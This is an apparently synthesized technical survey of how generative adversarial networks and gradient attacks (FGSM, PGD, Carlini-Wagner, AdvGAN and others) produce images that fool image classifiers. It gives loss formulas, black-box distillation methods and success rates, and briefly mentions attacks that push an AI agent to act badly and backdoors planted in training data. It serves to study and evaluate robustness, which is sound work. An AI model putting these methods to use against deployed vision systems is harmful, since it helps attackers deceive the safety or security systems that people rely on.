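# Generative adversarial networks for fooling classifiers with little or no data

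## Classifiers, adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. A generator produces artificial images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the design as a way to make realistic data. Other researchers have since trained generators to make images that cause a separate image classifier to give the wrong label. Early methods needed the classifier's training images or similar ones, but later methods work with a few unrelated images, a single image, or none.

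Physical objects can also fool classifiers in this way. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to cause misclassification and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and colour triples the count. The network turns this list, written $x$, into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which is why, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains, one can read them as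 probabilities:

$$F(x)_j = \frac{e^{Z(x)_j}}{\sum_i e^{Z(x)_i}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax keeps the scores in order. An attacker who wants a wrong label therefore has to make a wrong class's logit larger than the right class's.

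During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the same loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the loss.

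### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that produced it. They got AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, to label a series of pictures "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero, whereas a network still classified half the digits correctly after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable to people.

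The "ostrich" attack is targeted, meaning it aims at one chosen wrong label $t$. An untargeted attack is easier because it accepts any wrong label. The difficulty of a targeted attack also varies with the label, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report separate results for random, easiest and hardest targets. They also point out that counting successes can mislead, because if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack can "succeed" on the other 20% of images without changing anything.

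To say how small a change is, researchers use norms. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the $n$ pixels. Its L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length and its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A change of 0.02 to each of 1,000 pixels has an L-infinity norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of about 0.63. Changing one pixel by 0.63 gives the same L2 norm, but it raises the L-infinity norm to 0.63 and leaves a visible speck in the picture. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for what people notice, but neither measures it faithfully, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

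### Why small changes can be enough

A linear classifier computes one score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by its sign. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, one per pixel, each of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then adds $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ to the score, and the 1,000 pixels together add 2.

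This shift raises a score of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27% for the positive class, to +1, or 73%, and the label flips. If the attacker had chosen the signs at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled and the score would typically have moved by about 0.06. The worst-case shift also grows with the size of the image, reaching 4 with 2,000 such pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than before.

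This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. Its evidence was that an attack that assumes the network is linear works. Later measurements complicate this explanation. A network made of piecewise-linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the attack's direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit is close to linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if the slope changes many times along the path but only slightly each time. Networks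 therefore do not seem to be strictly linear around an image, but a linear approximation is still accurate enough for an attack to work.

### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is that linear attack applied to a deep network. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

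Here $y$ is the correct label. A targeted attack uses the target label instead and subtracts the step. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which is large but leaves the digits legible, Goodfellow and colleagues caused one deep network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a defended classifier:

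$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y))\big)$$

If a step carries a pixel further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to that limit. FGSM is the case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$. To test whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjecture from this that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, but concede that there may be isolated stronger examples that such methods rarely find.

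FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that does the job. Its L2 version is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

with the pixels of $x + \delta$ kept between 0 and 1. The second term compares logits. It is positive as long as any class still beats the target $t$, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and a search finds the smallest value that works. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the obvious choice, did worst.

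All three attacks start afresh with every image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack may take thousands of gradient steps each time. A generator takes a lot of computation to train, but it can then produce each new adversarial example in one pass through the network, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Access and transfer

All three attacks need gradients of the target classifier, the network under attack. The FGSM and PGD formulas contain a gradient explicitly, and Carlini and Wagner solve their minimisation by gradient descent. The attacker must therefore have the classifier's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts knowledge of the training data as part of a white-box attack and classifies an attacker who has the model but not its data as "gray-box".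 Research papers often use "white-box" in a narrower sense, as Athalye and colleagues do when they define it as access to a classifier and its gradient. The narrower sense is useful here because it separates access to the model from access to data.

An attacker without gradients has two main options, one of which is to search using queries alone. Hanada gives a simple example with MNIST that starts from a picture of a 6, adds small random changes, and keeps a change only if the network still classifies the picture as a 6 and the picture has moved closer to a given 8. The final picture looks like an 8, but the network classifies it as a 6.

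The other option relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. The attacker trains a local substitute model, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the real target. In an early test by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial digits made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with layers of 100 units. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in the second network. The choice of substitute probably matters. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites studies that found similar perturbations across related architectures.

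### Generative adversarial networks

In a GAN, the generator $G$ starts from a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. The two networks have opposite aims in one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

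The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over real images and then over latent vectors. Training the discriminator increases the whole expression by moving $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator decreases the second term by making images on which $D$ is high. In practice, training alternates between updating $D$ on a batch of real and generated images and updating $G$ on a fresh batch of latent vectors. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the second term gives the generator hardly any gradient, so Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues recommend maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the minimax form is useful mainly for theory.

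In theory, the generator has a single best outcome, in which its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. The proof assumes that training can adjust the distribution directly, but real training adjusts a network's weights, so this outcome is not guaranteed. One known failure is collapse, in which $G$ maps many different latent vectors to the same image.

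Real images appear only in the first term, which trains the discriminator. The generator receives no images directly, only gradients that pass through $D$. Without real images, the discriminator has nothing to learn from, so a method that does without them must keep its output plausible some other way.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" describes two different situations, and early confusion between them led Goodfellow and colleagues to add a clarification to the conference version of the GAN paper. In a GAN, the adversary is a discriminator $D$ that keeps learning, so when the generator finds a weakness, the next update to $D$ tends to fix it. An adversarial example exploits a classifier with fixed weights, so the weakness remains. They also note there that a classifier can be made to confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person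 would look for. A generator trained only to fool a fixed classifier can therefore succeed by producing meaningless patterns.

Combining the two contests takes a second loss for the generator:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$$

The first term is low when the target classifier gives a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the chosen label $t$. It can be the cross-entropy towards $t$ or the logit comparison from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second term is the generator's usual GAN loss. At each step, the generated image goes into both the frozen classifier and the discriminator, and gradients from each flow back through the image into the generator's weights. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, which uses a loss of this form with an added limit on the size of the perturbation.

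The two terms conflict. A generator that matched the real images perfectly would fool a classifier that is 99% accurate only 1% of the time. The weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between realism and the attack success rate, which is the share of generated inputs that get the wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose.

### What an attack consumes

Methods for training such generators differ in what they demand of the attacker. Five resources cover most of the differences:

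- Images to train the generator. These may be the target classifier's own training set, proxy data (real images from another source), or nothing at all.
- A reference image at attack time. A generator that perturbs pictures needs one to perturb, and one-shot synthesis works from a single reference image with no training set. A generator that makes whole images from noise needs none.
- Gradients of the target classifier, which in practice means having its weights.
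- Queries to the target classifier. Their number matters, and so does the reply, since a full list of probabilities tells an attacker more than a bare label.
- Other pretrained models, such as a public classifier to serve as a substitute or a GAN that somebody else has trained.

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack use only two items on the list, a reference image and gradients. A generator with the combined loss above needs a training set and gradients during training, but can then run without access to the target.

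"Data-free" refers only to real images and doesn't restrict the last three items, so a data-free attack may still require the target's complete weights or a very large number of queries. Attacks that use pretrained models are harder to classify. An attacker who downloads a GAN that someone else trained on a million photographs has collected no images, but the attack still depends on those photographs.

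## Generators that perturb a given image

The earliest attack generators learned from many images how to alter a given image. The designs differ mainly in how they keep the altered image close to the original. Only some use a discriminator, so not all are GANs.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ that turns an image $x$ into an image $g(x)$ which the target classifier $F$ assigns to a chosen class $t$. Their loss has two terms, each a Euclidean ($L_2$) distance:

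$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(F(g(x)),\, r(F(x), t)\big)$$

The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the new image similar to the original. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for the new image with the desired probabilities $r$. To compute $r$, the attacker takes the probabilities for the original image, replaces the target class's entry with 1.5 times the largest one, and rescales them all to add up to 1. For example, if the third class is the target, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. Keeping the original class in second place should require a smaller change to the image than pushing the target's probability to 100%. The attacker computes $r$ from the classifier's own output, so the training images need no labels.

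On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained one network per target digit and varied $\lambda$. With the heaviest weight on similarity, the best of three architectures got the classifier to output the target label 69.1% of the time. With a tenth of that weight, it reached 95.9%, but the images looked less like the original digits. Success also depended on which target was paired with which image. In one test, ten networks had an average success rate of 82.5%, but all ten succeeded on only 283 of 1,000 digits.

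The adversarial digits transferred poorly. The success rate fell from 82.5% on the classifier used in training to between 7.7% and 28.9% on four others. It was 15.7% even on the one that differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the two left out to 34.7% and 64.1%.

Baluja and Fischer also attacked Inception-ResNet-v2, which classifies images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained each generator on about 128,000 of these photographs. Some generators redrew the whole picture. These succeeded between 56.6% and 92.1% of the time, depending on the architecture and the target, but tended to blur edges or leave checkerboard patterns. Others output only a perturbation to add to the photograph. These preserved the original better and succeeded 43.2% to 85.6%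 of the time on three targets, but they almost never produced the label "volcano", even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class. The perturbations also depended little on the input photograph. One generator added roughly the same piece of a soccer ball to every photograph, so it had in effect learned a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that fools the classifier on most images.

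### How AdvGAN works

AdvGAN, by Xiao and colleagues, also outputs a perturbation but adds a discriminator. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. The sum $x + G(x)$ goes to both the discriminator $D$, which compares it with unaltered images, and the frozen target classifier.

The discriminator's part of the loss is the GAN formula with $x + G(x)$ in place of an image made from noise:

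$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)\big]$$

The generator takes no latent vector, so once trained it always gives the same image the same perturbation. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, a common variant that makes GAN training more stable.

For the classifier loss they used the logit comparison from the Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of zero:

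$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+G(x))_i - Z(x+G(x))_t,\; 0\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, the digits 3, 7 and 8, the image shows a 3, and the target is 7. The logits start at 5, 2 and 1. The largest non-target logit is the one for 3, so the loss is 5 − 2 = 3. The generator can reduce the loss by lowering the logit for 3 or raising the logit for 7, and equal changes have equal effect. The logit for 8 has no effect unless it exceeds the logit for 3. After some training the logits might be 3.5, 3.2 and 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.3. At 3.0, 3.4 and 1.1, the target has the largest logit, the difference is −0.4, and the loss is zero.

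From then on, this image no longer pushes the generator towards the target. Cross-entropy would keep pushing, since the classifier gives the 7 a probability of only about 56%. With the logit loss, further training can focus on the other two terms, but the generator's examples may end up only just across the boundary between two classes.

The third loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)\big]$$

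If $c$ is 3, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.5 costs nothing and one with a norm of 4 costs 1. The generator minimises the weighted sum of all three, while the discriminator works against it on the middle term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

In targeted attacks on three undefended MNIST classifiers, Xiao and colleagues reached success rates of 97.1% to 98.3% while changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they limited the change to 8 of the 255 brightness steps and reached 94.7% against ResNet-32 and 99.3% against Wide ResNet-34. Against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, the success rate stayed below 30% in all their tests.

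### The ablation and the human test

To see what each loss contributes, Xiao and colleagues retrained the MNIST generator without some of the loss terms, keeping the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. With only the classifier loss and a plain penalty on the L2 norm, which is close to Baluja and Fischer's approach, the success rate was 86.2%. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised it to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator to complete the full loss raised it to 98.3%.

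The hinge helps because the test allows fairly large perturbations. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 8.4. A plain penalty pushes the generator to shrink perturbations even when they are well within the limit, while the hinge penalizes only those with an L2 norm above $c$.

The discriminator's 7.2 points are harder to explain, because its loss conflicts with the classifier loss and one would expect it to reduce the success rate. Perhaps its gradients steer training away from poor solutions, but the ablation does not test this and covers only one dataset and one limit. The formulas given for the two reduced losses also have no adjustable weights, so some of the difference could come from tuning.

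Xiao and colleagues also tested whether people notice the changes. They made 100 adversarial versions of ImageNet-style photographs, each aimed at a random wrong label, and all of them fooled the Inception-v3 classifier. Fifty online workers looked at pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 choices; guessing would give about 50%.

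The altered photographs were therefore about as convincing as the originals, but the discriminator may have contributed little to this. No pixel changed by more than 0.01, or two or three brightness steps out of 255, and people would struggle to see almost any pattern that faint. The study had no comparison set of photographs altered without a discriminator.

### Black-box targets

For black-box targets, Xiao and colleagues trained a substitute model to reproduce the target's output probabilities, a technique called distillation, and trained the generator against the substitute. They used images that were not in the target's training data.

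In static distillation, the attacker trains the substitute once, on ordinary images, and then leaves it fixed. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Update the generator and discriminator against the current substitute.
2. Send the generator's new images to the target, read its outputs, and retrain the substitute on these answers together with those for the original images.

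The difference was large, especially on CIFAR-10.

| Target classifier | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

A substitute trained on ordinary images can closely match the target on such images and still classify perturbed ones differently. The generator makes this worse because it searches for whatever fools the substitute, including errors that only the substitute makes. Retraining the substitute on the generator's output corrects these errors, so the generator then has to find weaknesses that the target shares. The static attack's success rates on MNIST fit this explanation, since they were highest against model C, which had the same architecture as the substitute. The CIFAR-10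 figures may overstate the static attack's success, since with ten classes about 10% of images belong to any given target class before any perturbation.

The dynamic method improves transfer but still relies on it, although Xiao and colleagues describe the method as independent of transfer. Every gradient comes from the substitute, and every example still has to work on a different network. The improvement requires extra queries, and the paper doesn't report how many. If an attacker used 10,000 images and repeated the two steps 50 times, the generated images alone would take 500,000 queries, each returning a full list of probabilities.

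### When the speed pays off

Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial images takes less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than 3 hours with an optimisation attack of the Carlini-Wagner type. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021) give 0.7 seconds for PGD in *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*. These times exclude training the generator. If training took an hour, AdvGAN would make up that time after about 330 images compared with the optimisation attack, which needs at least 10.8 seconds per image. Compared with FGSM, AdvGAN saves only about 0.00005 seconds per image.

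| Alternative attack | Time for 1,000 images | Images needed to recover one hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | more than 3 hours | about 330 |
| PGD | 0.7 s | about 5.2 million |
| FGSM | 0.06 s | about 72 million |

PGD is the most informative comparison, because it is much stronger than FGSM and much faster than optimisation. Attacking each of the 10,000 MNIST test images once would take less time with PGD than with AdvGAN. AdvGAN also needs a separate generator for every target class, which multiplies the training time by ten on MNIST and by 1,000 on ImageNet.

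The generator's speed also depends on its size. FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the target classifier, and Baluja and Fischer expect a generator to be faster than FGSM only if it is no larger than the classifier.

Speed matters most when an attacker has to perturb images as they arrive, as with live video. A trained generator also keeps working if the attacker loses access to the target's weights.

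### A size limit built into the generator

AdvGAN's hinge loss discourages large perturbations but does not rule them out. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, instead scaled the generator's output before adding it to the image:

$$\delta = G(x) \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right)$$

Under an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps, a perturbation whose largest change is 40 steps is scaled to a quarter of its size. Scaling keeps every perturbation within the limit, during training and afterwards, so the generator needs no size penalty and its only loss is the fooling loss. For untargeted attacks, this loss is the negative logarithm of the classifier's cross-entropy with the correct class. The logarithm reduces the reward for making an already bad misclassification worse, so images that the classifier still gets right carry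 more weight.

The same network can make a universal perturbation if its input is a fixed pattern of random noise instead of the image. Poursaeed and colleagues trained both kinds of generator on ImageNet classifiers and measured how often the label changed. The rates below are for a limit of 10 steps and no particular target.

| Classifier | One perturbation for all images | A perturbation for each image |
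|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

A generator that receives the image could ignore it and output the universal pattern, so in principle it should never do worse than a universal generator. It did worse on VGG-16, which means that training had not found the best available solution. Poursaeed and colleagues also noticed that the image-dependent generators converged on simple patterns that worked on most images, much as Baluja and Fischer's had. Adapting to the image helped much more in targeted attacks on Inception-v3. Image-dependent perturbations produced the target label 89.1% of the time, averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes, compared with 52.0% for universal ones.

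Generating a perturbation for Inception-v3 took 0.28 milliseconds per photograph, at least 28 times AdvGAN's listed time per image. The break-even points above are therefore specific to Xiao and colleagues' measurements.

### One generator for every target

Training a separate generator for each target class becomes impractical when there are 1,000 classes. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) instead used a single generator that takes the target label as a second input. One part of the network extracts features from the image, another encodes the label, and a decoder turns the combined result into an adversarial image. During training, each image gets a random target. The loss is the cross-entropy towards that target plus a penalty on the L2 distance from the original image. The method uses no discriminator.

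Han and colleagues trained one generator for 280,000 steps to cover all ImageNet classes. They estimate that the earlier designs would need 1,000 generators and 120 million steps. The classifier used in training, either VGG-16 or ResNet-152, still gave the single generator's images the requested label more than 98% of the time.

Targeted transfer on ImageNet was much weaker. Examples made for VGG-16 got the requested label 66.8% of the time on the closely related VGG-19 but at most 2.5% of the time on ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, transfer from VGG-16 to a ResNet worked about 90% of the time, and Han and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's many classes. Learning many targets at once seems to improve transfer. With equal training, examples made for a CIFAR-10 ResNet succeeded on VGG-16 67.7% of the time when the generator had learned all targets and 58.7% when it had learned only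 one. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between targets forces the generator to learn more general features.

Bai and colleagues combined a target input with a discriminator. Their discriminator also learns to recover the correct label of perturbed images, using PGD examples made during training. The generator therefore has to fool two classifiers, one of which keeps improving. It reached a 92.9% success rate on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it reached 95.4% on ResNet-32 and 95.8% on Wide ResNet-34, slightly better than AdvGAN on ResNet-32 and worse on Wide ResNet-34. Their paper shows the reverse because it swaps AdvGAN's two results.

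More recent work has improved targeted transfer between dissimilar networks. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the usual one-dimensional label code with a two-dimensional array. In one test, the generator was trained against Inception-v3, and its perturbed images were JPEG-compressed before being given to VGG-16. Compression removes some fine detail, including part of the perturbation. At JPEG quality 75, the success rate over eight target classes was 46.0%, compared with 34.1% for CGNC, an earlier generator with one-dimensional codes.

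### Repeated steps and distilled attacks

A generator makes its perturbation in one pass, while PGD can correct its perturbation over many steps. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) tries to recover some of that advantage with an auto-regressive generator, which works in several rounds and builds each on the results of earlier ones. The gain over AdvGAN is uneven. At a perturbation size of 8, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 21.4% for transfer between Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and from 13.9% to 27.1% between Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. For the second pair, however, AdvGAN was slightly ahead at sizes 9 and 10.

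*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) applies both one-step and repeated generators to time series, such as records of power consumption. The classifiers choose between two classes, so the generator learns to make them output the opposite label. Its perturbation is $\varepsilon \tanh(G(x))$, where tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. After training, the sign function replaces tanh, so every point in the series moves by the full $\varepsilon$. The repeated version applies the generator up to 20 times, in smaller steps.

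In a comparison with both versions on nine combinations of dataset and classifier, ten-step iterative FGSM, which is close to PGD, changed more labels in six. The comparison also favors the generators, because each generator result is the best across several architectures. The generators are faster, since they need no backward pass through the classifier at attack time.

*GENADA* presents its setting as black-box, but training these generators takes gradients of the target classifier at every step. A second method in the paper reduces this need by distilling the attack itself, whereas AdvGAN's distillation copies the classifier. It has three stages:

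1. Run iterative FGSM once on every training series and store the resulting perturbations.
2. Train a generator to reproduce the stored perturbations, using the squared difference as the loss.
3. Apply the generator to new series in a single pass.

Only the first stage requires the target's gradients. The largest of the three datasets has 613 training series, so ten FGSM steps per series take 6,130 gradient computations. The generator keeps tanh at attack time because the stored perturbations contain intermediate values, and the sign function could output only the two extremes.

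Baronov and colleagues argue that a generator can exceed the success rate of the attack it copies only if it copies the attack imperfectly. One generator did so on two classifiers for the largest dataset. The amount of data also affected success. On a dataset with only 50 training series, the best generators kept most of the original attack's success, but weaker architectures lost much of it.

Access to part of a target can also be enough. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker trains a generator against a public encoder, a pretrained network that turns images into features and that other people build classifiers on. The attacker chooses one "threat image", and the generator learns to alter other images so that their features resemble the threat image's. Classifiers built on the encoder should then classify the altered images as they would the threat image. The attacker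 needs a set of images and the encoder, but not the final classifier.

### What the discriminator adds

A size limit caps how much each pixel can change, while a discriminator penalises visible patterns within that limit that would reveal that the image was altered. Researchers disagree about whether the discriminator's benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

Xiao and colleagues' ablation of AdvGAN on MNIST is the main evidence that a discriminator also makes the attack more successful. Poursaeed and colleagues found the opposite when they added a discriminator loss to their generator, but they describe the results only as "sub-optimal" and give no figures. Han and colleagues' generator exceeds 98% success on ImageNet classifiers without a discriminator, so high success against a known, undefended classifier does not depend on having one.

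The evidence that the discriminator improves appearance is more direct. *SEBA* (2025) describes a generator that alters the camera images of an AI agent to make it act badly. Removing the discriminator raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far the altered images are from clean ones, from 62.4 to 97.2. The damage to the agent's performance changed much less. An agent is not an image classifier, but the loss terms would also suggest that the discriminator mainly affects appearance.

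*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) gives a partial counterexample. It studies backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training data so that the finished classifier reacts to them later. Replacing the discriminator with an L-infinity limit made the attack ineffective. The generator trained together with a helper network that had to recognise its patterns, and without a discriminator it apparently produced signals that only the helper could detect. AdvGAN's white-box generator has no such helper, because it trains against the frozen target itself. The backdoor failure is closer to the one in static distillation, where the generator learns to fool a substitute but the result fails on the real target.

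A discriminator should matter more for appearance when the size limit is looser. A limit of 0.01 per pixel, as in the human test, is enough by itself to make most changes hard to see. The limit of 0.3 used on MNIST lets a generator add clearly visible marks, which a discriminator could suppress. Xiao and colleagues ran their ablation only at 0.3 and measured only attack success, so their results don't show how much the discriminator improved the images' appearance.

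## Generators that make whole images from noise

AdvGAN and the other generators described so far alter an existing image, and the result has to stay close to the original. A generator that makes a complete image from a latent vector doesn't need an input image. An attacker can search for latent vectors whose images fool the target classifier, possibly starting from a real image, or retrain the generator so that nearly all its images fool the classifier.

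### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined what such an attack should produce. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look legitimate to people, $o(x)$ the label a human judge gives to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are the legitimate images on which the two disagree:

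$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The definition for perturbation attacks adds a condition. Somewhere in the test set $\mathcal{T}$ there must be a nearby image $x'$ that the classifier gets right and that has the same human label:

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon,\; f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The distance limit removes the need for a human judge, because nobody has to look at $x$ to know what it shows if it is close enough to a labelled image. An image made from noise has no original to measure from. Requiring it to be close to some other image would be pointless, since two people's handwritten 3s can be far apart in every norm. But without the limit, someone has to establish what each generated image shows.

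The wider definition also includes ordinary mistakes. A classifier that correctly labels 98.4% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits mislabels 160 of them, and every legible one is an unrestricted adversarial example. With a generator, the attacker can produce such images on demand, choosing the true class and often the wrong label.

### Searching the latent space of a class-conditional GAN

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator $g(z, y)$ takes a latent vector $z$ and a class label $y$. A third network, the auxiliary classifier $c$, learns to predict the class of real and generated images. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real and that $c$ assigns to class $y$. After training, the attacker freezes every network and adjusts only $z$.

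To get an image of class $y_s$ that the target labels $y_t$, the attacker draws a random starting vector $z^0$ with $m$ entries and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives to label $y$. The first term falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second keeps $z$ near its starting point. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an entry that moves from 0.50 to 0.58 costs nothing, and one that moves to 0.75 adds 0.15 to the sum. Without this term, searches from different starting points might all end at the same image. The third term is low as long as the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source class.

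Each search takes 100 to 500 gradient steps, which require white-box access to the target. If the target still doesn't give the label $y_t$, the attacker draws a new $z^0$ and tries again. Song and colleagues explain the method's success by applying the linear argument for small perturbations to the entries of $z$ instead of pixels.

A noise-augmented variant uses $g(z, y_s) + \varepsilon_a \tanh(\tau)$ as the image and optimises $\tau$, an array the size of the image, together with $z$. This adds an ordinary perturbation of at most $\varepsilon_a$ per pixel to the generated picture. Song and colleagues set $\varepsilon_a$ to 0.3 on MNIST, where the perturbation is easily visible, and to 0.03 on their other two datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifiers sorted into male and female).

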